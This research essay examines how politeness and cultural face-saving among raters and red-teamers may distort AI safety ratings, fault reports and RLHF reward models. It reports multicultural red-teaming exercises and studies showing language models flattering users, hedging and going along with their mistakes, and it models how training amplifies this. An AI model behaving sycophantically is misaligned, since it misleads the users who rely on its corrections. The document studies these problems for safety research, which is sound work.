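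Other evidence from D3CODE suggests that raters in different regions apply different standards. Half the raters received a definition of "extremely offensive" language, covering profanity and insults aimed at a person or group, while the rest used their own. The regions differed somewhat less when raters had the definition, so some of the disagreement was probably about what "offensive" means, but significant differences remained.

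The participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns. People who scored one point higher than their country's average on care, the concern to avoid hurting others, rated the comments 0.14 points more offensive. Differences in care and in purity, the concern to avoid bodily and spiritual contamination, accounted for part of the gap between regions. This suggests that the raters applied their own morals when judging the comments.

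The questionnaire asks people how far they accept statements such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard", so a habit of giving high scores could raise both a person's moral scores and their ratings of offence. Such a habit might explain why the raters who endorsed all six concerns most strongly were mainly from India's region, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. But if it also explained the regional differences, all six concerns should have helped account for them, and only care and purity did.

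D3CODE also contains a hint that raters were protecting their own face by not admitting confusion. Raters could choose "I do not understand this message". Those in Oceania, North America and Western Europe chose it for about 6% of comments, compared with 3% in Arab countries and Latin America, and 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Yet all the comments were in English, so Australians and Canadians probably had less trouble understanding them than people in China.

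Raters elsewhere may have been unwilling to admit that they were confused, like the people in Cincinnati who offered opinions about an imaginary law. They had good reason not to admit it, because the researchers had accepted only people who claimed to read and write English well. Or native speakers may notice more easily when a comment makes no sense without the rest of the discussion. Davani and colleagues removed the answers in which raters said they were confused before analysing the ratings, but any guesses by raters who didn't understand are still in the data.

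### Whether a higher score means greater harm

Two groups can have the same average score and still mean different things by a 3. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues developed two measures of whether higher scores correspond to greater severity in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025). Both measures need a reference that divides items into safe and unsafe. For the images in DIVE, one reference came from expert raters who followed written guidelines.

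The first measure, *monotonic precision area*, is high if, among the images a group rated, the share that the reference counts as unsafe rises clearly from one score to the next. The second, *weighted recall area*, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image received a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Both run from 0 to 1.

Suppose two groups use all five scores equally often, with these results:

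| Score | Unsafe images in group 1 | Unsafe images in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% |

Both groups give 0 mostly to safe images and 4 mostly to unsafe ones, but in group 2 a rating of 3 indicates no more danger than a 1. The first measure is 0.67 for group 1 and 0.53 for group 2. The second differs less, at 0.75 and 0.68. A developer could use group 2's ratings to separate the safest images from the least safe, but should be wary of training a model on the differences between the middle ratings.

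Latino and East Asian raters had the lowest results on the first measure when the experts were the reference. For East Asian raters, the share of unsafe images didn't rise consistently as scores went from 1 to 3. Yet both groups did about as well as others on the second measure, so they could still tell safe images from unsafe ones. This pattern might arise because the raters used the middle of the scale cautiously, or because their view of moderate harm differed from the experts' guidelines.

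Mishra and colleagues then compared each group's ratings with those of ordinary raters outside the group, instead of with the experts'. Black raters had the lowest results on both measures in this comparison, but not in the one with the experts. If they had simply used the scale carelessly or cautiously, they should have done poorly in both comparisons. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may miss harms that a historically marginalised group perceives, while the experts' guidelines were broad enough to include them.

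The measures therefore show how well a group's scores match a particular view of harm, and a low result doesn't show whether the group softened its scores or disagreed with that view. Mishra and colleagues found the same problem in a dataset of 107,620 online comments, where higher scores from people who considered religion important corresponded less closely to how severe the other raters judged the comments to be. They advise developers to examine the items behind such a result and warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

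### Mild scores from inconsistent raters

Some mild ratings come from people whose judgements are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for requests with similar meanings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale of 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

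The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Across all raters, greater inconsistency was associated with lower average harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65, which is strong for this kind of data.

Courtesy doesn't explain the link well, since a rater who is polite about harm should rate both versions of the reactor request mildly. Inattention could contribute, because random scores would pull the average for dangerous requests towards 50. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks. The link may also be partly arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent.

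Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters' demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioural characteristics predicted inconsistency. These characteristics explained little or none of the variation, although small effects remain possible. A developer therefore couldn't identify inconsistent raters by screening for them. The result also makes it less likely that a group's politeness norms caused the mild scores, since background should then have predicted inconsistency to some extent.

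### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Experts also differ consistently in how severely they rate, and interviews can help explain why. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. They then rated the answers independently, without knowing which model had written each one.

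The three psychiatrists' overall averages on a five-point scale were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. They differed most on whether an answer made an AI's limits clear. On that question, the most lenient psychiatrist, Expert A, averaged 3.82, and the strictest, Expert C, averaged 2.13. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including almost all of those that Expert A gave a 4.

In interviews after the ratings, Experts A and C described different standards, though from the scores alone Expert A might seem polite and Expert C blunt. Expert C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert C's reason was that a chatbot has no information about how isolated its users are or whom they can turn to. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

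People can invent reasons for their behaviour afterwards, so the interviews don't rule out tact as an influence. But Expert C's rule fits the scores closely, because few of the answers contained the explicit reminder. The three psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers on suicide than on attention deficit disorder, which suggests that the disagreement wasn't just a fixed habit of scoring high or low. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different views of how much risk is acceptable and how directive an AI should be.

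Averaging the scores would hide this disagreement. Experts A and C's scores for making an AI's limits clear average about 3, which reflects neither expert's standard. Turning their scores into comparisons between answers would remove any constant gap between the two experts, but it would also remove most of Expert C's influence, because Expert C gave both answers a 2 in 85% of the possible pairs from the 360 answers.

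## Red-teaming: attacking politely, judging mildly and reporting upward

Developers look for a model's faults by *red-teaming*, which means trying to make it misbehave. The raters in the previous sections mostly judged answers that already existed. Red-teamers also have to provoke the bad answers and tell the developer about them, and courtesy could hinder both. No published study appears to measure whether it does. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people deliver bad news, surveys of employees, and a few red-teaming exercises with participants from several countries.

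### How a fault goes unreported

To find out whether a chatbot will repeat insults about a religious minority, someone has to write a message that invites them, perhaps by sounding prejudiced. That could be embarrassing, especially if colleagues will read the transcript with the writer's name on it. If nobody writes such a message, the transcripts won't show whether the chatbot has this fault.

If someone does write an attack prompt, a rater has to decide whether the chatbot's reply is harmful, and a lenient rater may pass a borderline one. Someone then has to tell the company that its product failed, and may call a serious failure minor or omit it out of courtesy.

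Small losses at each step multiply. Suppose a blunt team would report 100 faults in a model. A more polite team never writes the prompts that would expose a fifth of them, rates a fifth of the harmful replies it gets as acceptable, and leaves a fifth of the rest out of its report. It reports 51 faults (100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the blunt team tested a second model with half as many faults, it would report about the same number, and a developer who compared the two totals would wrongly conclude that the models were equally safe.

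Verdicts on harm vary even when politeness plays no part. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had reviewers re-examine 1,000 attacks on Anthropic's early models, and agreement on which had succeeded was only poor to fair. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated and human-written standards of harm to the same replies from two models. The choice of standard and cut-off changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked safer.

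### Keeping quiet about bad news

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the *MUM effect*, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment by Rosen and Tesser (1970) that gave the effect its name. While each of 36 participants worked on a task, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should call home for some good news or some bad news. An accomplice playing the absent participant then arrived. All but one of the participants mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% said so, but when it was bad only 26% did, even after the accomplice asked whether they knew anything else. A red-teamer could similarly mention a failure without saying how serious it was.

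In a follow-up by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee (1972), every participant passed on good news to the person it concerned, but only half passed on bad news. When a neutral third person came back instead, 85% told that person about the call and whether the news was good or bad. Red-teamers may therefore be franker with an outside organiser than with the people who built the model.

It is less clear whether a web form would make red-teamers franker. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes an experiment by Bond and Anderson in which people had to give someone a test result. They delivered bad results more slowly than good ones only if they believed the recipient could see them doing it. But in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, reluctance was about the same face to face, by text message and by email. This suggests that people also hold back because they don't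 want to upset the recipient, which a form wouldn't change. A safety team that has asked for faults should be less upset by them than someone receiving bad personal news, so this reluctance may be much weaker in red-teaming.

This reluctance also appears outside Asia. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The people who found them didn't know the recipient, but when the message was important, they forwarded fewer cards with bad news than with good news in every city except Madrid.

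### Speaking up to a superior

If face explains silence at work, employees should speak up less where power distance is high. *Breaking the Silence Culture* (Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt, 2005) tested this with a survey of 136,018 employees in 421 units of one multinational company across 24 countries. It measured silence by how often people chose "No Opinion" on 21 questions on topics such as their last appraisal and their managers' leadership.

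Employees in countries with higher power distance chose "No Opinion" more often, but the link was weak (coefficient 0.15), and power distance explained only an extra 2% of the variation between units. Involving employees in activities such as quality meetings, together with a climate in which they felt free to disagree, explained a further 16%. In countries with high power distance, the meetings were associated with less silence only where that climate was strong. Some employees who chose "No Opinion" may not have been withholding a view.

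In *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021) asked 8,222 employees in 33 countries why they had kept quiet about problems at work. Where power distance was higher, people more often said that speaking up would change nothing, or that they wanted to protect others. They were no more likely to mention fear. When the analysis took two other cultural traits into account, only the link with believing that speaking up would change nothing remained clear. Collectivism within close groups had no significant effect, although Knoll and colleagues had expected it to increase protective silence because of face. The countries did not fit the usual stereotypes either, since silence was low in China and high in Canada. However, scores for national culture were available for only 21 of the 35 samples, so the study could have missed modest effects.

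In software engineering, which is closer to red-teaming, Sajeev and Crnkovic (2012), in *Will They Report It?*, also found no significant difference between regions in whether graduate software engineers would report bad news about a project. The listener's background may matter more than the speaker's. Ng, Van Dyne and Ang (2019), in *Speaking out and speaking up in multicultural settings*, argue that people speak up less to listeners from a culture unlike their own because they are unsure what is appropriate. If so, a red-teamer in Hanoi could be frank with a Vietnamese organiser and guarded with a company in California.

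### Nine countries in Singapore

The best-documented multicultural exercise is the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises tests of AI systems. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 people from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam took part in person, and 308 people from seven countries joined a later online round.

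Most of those invited to Singapore were experts in language or culture. A University of Tokyo announcement (2024) lists the organisations behind Japan's six participants, including two universities, a national research institute and the country's AI safety institute. Such experts may be more used to criticising than ordinary paid raters are.

Participants looked for cultural stereotypes in the replies of four models, first in English and then in a language of their region. When they found one, they flagged the reply and gave a reason. A rater then accepted or rejected the flag, and the team earned points for each accepted one. The in-person results were:

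| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Staff linked to IMDA | A rater appointed for each country |
| Replies flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Flags accepted | 408 | 927 |
| Acceptance rate | 49.2% | 67.2% |

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted flags. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that participants' language skills and other factors affected the result. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) omits this warning and reports that the safeguards were weaker.

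Different raters judged the English and regional-language flags, so comparing the two acceptance rates doesn't isolate the models' behaviour. But the difference in raters can't account for most of the imbalance. If the English raters had also accepted 67.2% of flags, regional languages would still have produced about 62% of the total, because participants flagged many more replies in them. Participants may have found more bias in those languages, written more fluently in their own language, or benefited from practice, since they could reuse their English prompts.

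*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study in Nigeria, offers better evidence that the language matters. It found that GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of prompts in English but only 1% in Yoruba. Polite raters could hardly have changed these figures, because software flagged the refusals before people checked them. Two raters also agreed well on harm in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, although they might both have judged mildly out of politeness.

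### What the Singapore counts can't compare

The nine countries can't be ranked by bluntness from their counts because they tested different languages and different sets of three models, and people in each country wrote their own prompts about local stereotypes. IMDA reports that acceptance rates varied widely between countries and that raters brought their own ideas of what counted as bias. Many also found it hard to classify borderline replies as either harmful or not harmful.

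Malaysia and Singapore come closest to a fair comparison, because both tested in Malay and used the same three models. Even there, a difference in their counts could come from the prompts or the raters.

The exercise's design also limited several kinds of courtesy. Codenames hid which company had made each model, so participants had less reason to spare a particular developer. They earned points for reporting faults. To learn how models behave in everyday use, the organisers told participants to write like ordinary users, which meant that few had to be openly offensive. Positively worded questions often drew biased replies too. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether people avoid writing rude or taboo prompts.

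Courtesy could even have raised the counts. Rejecting a flag meant telling a participant, often a compatriot, that they were wrong, and it denied their team points. A rater who wanted to avoid this would have accepted doubtful flags, making the model look worse. IMDA's report doesn't test for this, so a high count doesn't prove that raters judged frankly.

*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes another challenge that IMDA held in 2026. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, but they tested whether applications leaked data, so comparing the two challenges' results can't show whether participants became more or less frank.

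### Aya's quota of harmful prompts

For the AI company Cohere's multilingual Aya project, paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino wrote roughly 900 prompts in each language about listed types of harm (*The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, 2024). They translated the prompts into English and marked each harm as "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" if understanding it required knowledge of a culture or its history.

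The project aimed for a similar number of prompts in each of the eight languages, so the similar totals don't show that speakers were equally willing to write offensive ones. A reluctant writer can still deliver 900 prompts but make them milder or choose less embarrassing subjects. To detect this, a developer would have to compare the prompts' severity and subjects across languages, and even then a difference could reflect which harms matter locally rather than politeness.

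### Permission to be rude

The strongest reason to doubt that face matters much in red-teaming is that the job calls for offence. Writing a prejudiced prompt on request needn't make a red-teamer look prejudiced, and a developer that pays people to find faults loses more face if a customer finds them first. The Singapore participants were willing to report faults, since raters rejected or disputed about 40% of their flags. But they earned points for reporting, and their flags don't show what the participants chose not to write.

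An experiment by Head and colleagues also suggests that a role can change how people handle bad news. Students playing managers had to tell their subordinates about budget decisions. They delivered bad news in person more often than by telephone or memo, although the researchers had expected them to choose more distant channels. Because the students could not withhold the news, the experiment shows only how people deliver bad news when they have to.

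Another objection is that local participants find harms that outsiders miss, which may more than make up for any reluctance to report them. In one Singapore example, a model wrote a dialogue between three prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The participant recognised racial stereotypes that many foreign readers would miss. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that institutions in richer Western countries create most red-teaming datasets, largely in English, so harms to other groups may go unexamined. If local participants noticed 80 faults and withheld a quarter, they would still report 60, more than outsiders who noticed only 40 and reported them all.

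### A comparison that would isolate face

An experiment could measure withholding by changing who receives the reports. In each country, a random half of the participants would send named reports to the developer, and the rest would send anonymous reports to an independent organisation. Both groups would test the same models in the same language, and the same raters would judge their transcripts without knowing which group produced them.

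Suppose participants in country A report 60 faults to the independent organisation and 45 to the developer, while those in country B report 40 and 38. Country A reports more faults in both cases, but its total drops by 25% when the reports go to the developer, compared with 5% in country B. Differences in language and local standards can't easily explain those drops, because they affect both halves of each country's group. If the drops were similar in every country, participants might still be withholding faults out of courtesy, but not more in one culture than another.

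If named participants reported fewer faults than anonymous ones, the transcripts would help show why. If the named participants wrote milder prompts, they had held back while attacking. If they provoked just as many harmful replies but reported fewer, they had either judged the replies more mildly or kept quiet about them. To tell which, the organisers could ask some participants for a private verdict on each reply before they write their reports. The organisers should also include some replies with known faults, to detect any carelessness that comes with anonymity.

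## How a reward model learns the distortion and training enlarges it

Politeness can affect a reward model even when raters only compare answers, although being equally lenient towards every answer then makes no difference. Some raters may avoid choosing the answer they think is better, and others may choose a wrong answer because it is tactful. Avoiding a choice usually just weakens the preference the reward model learns, but choosing tactful wrong answers can reverse it. Further training can then turn a slight reversal into a strong habit. Researchers have found a preference for agreeable answers in real preference data, but it is mostly weak, and they haven't shown that raters were hiding their opinions.

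### When raters avoid judging

Suppose 80% of raters would choose the better of two answers if they judged frankly. But 40% of all raters dislike finding fault and click at random instead. The share of comparisons that the better answer wins is then

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. The gap would be ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 with frank raters, but it is ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75 with the random clicks.

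The better answer still wins more often, because random clicks pull every result towards 50% but can't push it past that point, provided that raters on both sides are equally likely to click at random. But random clicks limit how large a gap the reward model can learn. If an answer had an error so bad that every frank rater rejected it, the random clicks would still give it 20% of the wins. The learned gap would be 1.39, the same as if all the raters were frank and only 80% of them minded the fault. This kind of politeness therefore shrinks the learned gap most for the worst faults.

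It can also reverse the result if only the people who see the fault avoid judging. In the example, the worse answer would win if more than three-quarters of those who prefer the better one clicked at random while everyone else chose the answer they preferred.

A smaller gap is also easier for other preferences to outweigh. Suppose the reward model has learned from other comparisons, where nobody held back, to add one point for length. If the worse answer is the longer one and the two effects add up, it would score 0.39 points below the better answer with frank raters, but 0.25 points above it with the random clicks.

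### When raters reward tact

Now suppose a user has made a mistake, and one of the two answers tactfully goes along with it. One group of raters chooses this tactful but wrong answer 80% of the time, and the other group chooses it 30% of the time. If the more tactful group makes up a share s of the workforce, the wrong answer wins this share of comparisons:

0.8 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5 × s

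The wrong answer wins a majority of comparisons once s exceeds 40%. At s = 50%, it wins 55%, and the reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 in its favour.

The more tactful raters in this example may be sincere, so nobody has to be concealing an opinion. The gap of 0.20 doesn't match either group's preferences. The more tactful raters' choices alone would give a gap of 1.39 in favour of the wrong answer, and the other group's would give one of 0.85 against it.

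### How training enlarges a small gap

If the last stage of RLHF works perfectly, the trained model has a standard form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / B)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to request x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. The score is r, and B is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

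For any two answers, this training multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap / B). A small B means a weak penalty, so the model can move further towards whatever scores well. In the tact example, the gap is 0.20, so training with B = 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the wrong one about seven times as often as the right one.

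Since exp(gap) is the odds among the raters, training raises those odds to the power 1/B. A model that starts from even odds reproduces the raters' split when B = 1 and raises their odds to the tenth power when B = 0.1.

| Share of more tactful raters | Comparisons the wrong answer wins | Reward gap in its favour | How often the trained model gives it (B = 1) | How often the trained model gives it (B = 0.1) |
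|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |

A developer who raised the share of more tactful raters from 30% to 50% would therefore make a rare mistake the model's usual answer. Real groups of raters probably differ much less than these two, because culture explained so little of the variation in safety ratings. If the more tactful raters chose the wrong answer 52% of the time and the others 48%, the same change in hiring would raise the trained model's share of wrong answers from 42% to 50%.

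Withheld criticism does much less harm under the same conditions. With B = 0.1, training on frank raters' choices would favor the better answer by about a million to 1. The random clicks reduce this to about 1,900 to 1, a difference no user would notice.

The starting model also matters. If it gave the tactful but wrong answer only 1% of the time, training with a gap of 0.20 and B = 0.1 would raise that to 7%, compared with 88% if it had started at 50%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the general point that training has little to amplify if the starting model is already confident of the right answer whatever the user believes.

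They also consider a model that can give many different answers, some agreeing with the user's mistake and some correcting it. They prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r / B) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones. When the penalty is strong (large B), the kind of answer with the higher average score becomes more common. When it is weak (small B), a few answers with exceptionally high scores can make their kind more common even if its average score is lower. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.2, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 1. If the model agreed with the mistake half the time before training, it would agree 45% of the time after training with B = 1. With B = 0.1, it would agree 97% of the time, nearly always by giving one of the rare high-scoring answers.

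Corrections can score higher on average than an agreeing answer even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections, but 90% prefer a tenth, especially clear correction to the agreeing answer. The average score of the ten corrections is then slightly higher than the agreeing answer's, because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the nine slight preferences for agreement. Raters who are usually tactful could therefore still teach a model to correct people if they strongly favor a good correction when they see one.

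Shapira and colleagues' results assume unlimited preference data and a training process that finds the best possible solution. Developers have neither, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

### Why more raters don't help

If each of 100 independent raters has a 55% chance of preferring an answer, that answer would lose the majority vote about one time in six. With 10,000 raters, it would almost never lose. If raters favor a wrong answer at that rate out of tact, hiring more raters of the same kind makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

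Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, express this as a formula:

recorded rate = p₀ + f × δ

Without some shared influence, raters would choose an answer at rate p₀. If a share f of judgements is made under that influence, and the influence changes the rate by δ, the overall rate is p₀ + fδ. In the example of tact, p₀ is 0.30 and f and δ are both 0.5, so the overall rate is 0.55. The formula doesn't include the number of raters.

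Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. Their paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but contains no measurements of raters. They mention culture only as something that might change the size of the effect. The algebra applies equally to a shared habit of courtesy, but it isn't evidence that raters have one.

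In one illustration, a small bias in the ratings leads to a much larger one in the model's answers. If face-saving norms influenced 20% of judgements, and raised the chance of choosing a comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those cases, an even split would become 53% to 47%. The reward gap between the two answers would be 0.12. With B = 0.1, a model that started from even odds would then give the comforting answer 3.3 times as often as the other.

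Raters who share an employer, a region and a set of instructions may also make similar judgements, so each additional rater contributes less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics:

D = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each cluster, ρ is how strongly their judgements are correlated, and D is the factor by which the effective number of raters shrinks. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for raters of AI answers, so 0.1 is only an example. The correlation wouldn't change the size of the bias, but it would make the bias harder to measure.

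The usual check on a reward model can miss the problem too. Developers hold out some of the ratings and test whether the reward model predicts them. If the same courteous raters supplied both the training and held-out ratings, a reward model that has learned their courtesy will predict the held-out ratings better than one that hasn't. To detect the distortion, a developer would need ratings from people who don't share the habit, or answers with known faults.

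### Whether raters favour face-saving answers

The example of tact assumes that some raters choose agreeable answers over correct ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to test this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature increased the chance that raters preferred an answer.

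Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% chance corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With B = 0.1, that gap would produce odds of 11 to 1 between two otherwise equal answers. Real answers usually differ in other ways, which can easily outweigh a gap of that size.

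Oprea and Bâra found almost no link between polite wording and winning in the same data, so the raters may have liked having their views confirmed without caring much how politely an answer did it.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, come closest to measuring face itself. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, drawing on Goffman and on Brown and Levinson. Their test, ELEPHANT, uses an AI judge to look for several face-preserving behaviours in advice. The table shows how often these behaviours appeared in answers to 3,027 personal questions, both from eight models (averaged) and from people.

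| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Using indirect language, such as hedges | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways of coping, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The models also excused people's behaviour in 42% of cases where users of a Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues caution that Reddit users are judging strangers and may not represent people in general; friends might well judge more gently.

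They then applied the test to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of preference data. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional reassurance and indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions or to suggest only ways of coping. So raters seem to have rewarded a gentle manner rather than a failure to challenge the user. One of the collections, UltraFeedback, was rated by AI, but it supplied only 99 of the requests.

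In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) studied a task much like a rater's. In their scenarios, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation. Each scenario gives the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and sometimes whether the speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both. People and three AI models wrote what the speaker would say, and 156 other people chose between human and model replies. They preferred the model's reply in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest, at 72%, when the speaker's aim was to be informative.

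Zhao and Hawkins found no significant difference in politeness strategies between the replies that people preferred and those they rejected. Politeness therefore may not explain why people preferred the models' replies, even though the models hedged more than people did, including when giving praise. In a separate multiple-choice test, models also sometimes softened bad news when the speaker was supposed to be purely informative. Zhao and Hawkins say they can't explain the preference, but they guess that some participants ignored the stated aim and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

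The largest recent study suggests that raters only weakly prefer agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI judge to rate answers on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user said. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's early data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

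Agreeing is often right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated the claims that deserved agreement from those that didn't. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. Part of the preference for agreement therefore rewards correct answers, although a reward model could still learn the cruder rule that agreement is good.

Face should matter most when a user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the chosen answer was 23.4 points more agreeable than the rejected one in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points more agreeable in Anthropic's data, but 2.3 points less agreeable in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena figure is the strongest sign of face-saving in these data. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own requests, so they may have been protecting their own face.

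Shapira and colleagues similarly suggest that raters may favour an answer because it seems supportive or "face-saving", or because they share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that if shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. Anthropic's raters also wrote their own messages, but the evidence from them is mixed. Their pull towards agreement was small when a moral or personal claim was wrong, but was 14.7 points when the claim was open to dispute.

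### From preference data to trained models

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether existing reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with false beliefs. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

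They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers optimises the score more strongly, as a smaller B does. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward model favoured endorsing the mistake and decreased on the others. This supports the theory's main prediction, that optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward model already has. However, the questions were mostly about facts, and correcting a trivia answer threatens a user's face much less than criticising their novel.

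Earlier results were also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others less common. They suggest that agreement is only one of several things the reward model had learned to favour.

In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked a bias as it grew during training. They replaced human raters with AI judges, which scored answers using written criteria based on values such as empathy and supportiveness. For "social harmony", the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small model with criteria that emphasised the value and another with criteria that favoured its opposite.

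The copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000. A small bias in the judge can therefore have a growing effect on the model as training continues. But the effect was modest even though the researchers had selected values likely to produce sycophancy. Values they picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

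There is also evidence that models learn most of their sycophancy before preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. They tested these versions with ELEPHANT and two other sycophancy measures. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

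On ELEPHANT, the models scored 41% to 53% after learning to predict text and 75% to 84% after learning to imitate examples of good answers. Preference training then changed the scores by −2.4 to +4.0 points. If these models are typical, a developer who removed all courtesy from the preference data would still have a sycophantic model.

This result is weaker evidence against the theory of face-saving raters than it first appears. Many of the example answers came from larger models that had already been preference-trained, and Yang and colleagues say they can't rule out that sycophancy entered that way. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, GPT-4o supplied example answers for Tülu 3, one of the three models, and also rated the newly generated answers in Tülu 3's preference data. If human raters' courtesy reached Tülu 3, much of it may have come through GPT-4o. The study is therefore better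 evidence about how developers now train small open models than about what happens when a company trains directly on human ratings.

### Sincere taste, hidden criticism and culture

A rater who sincerely prefers a comforting reply records the same choice as one who privately thinks the blunter reply is better but feels unkind choosing it. The reward model learns the same thing from both, so even a strong preference for face-saving answers in the data wouldn't show that raters hid their views.

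A warmly written reply may also be clearer, and an AI judge that measures warmth could confuse the two. Sharma and colleagues tried to separate such qualities statistically, but only for the 23 features they had chosen. None of these studies asked raters for their private opinions and compared them with the choices they recorded.

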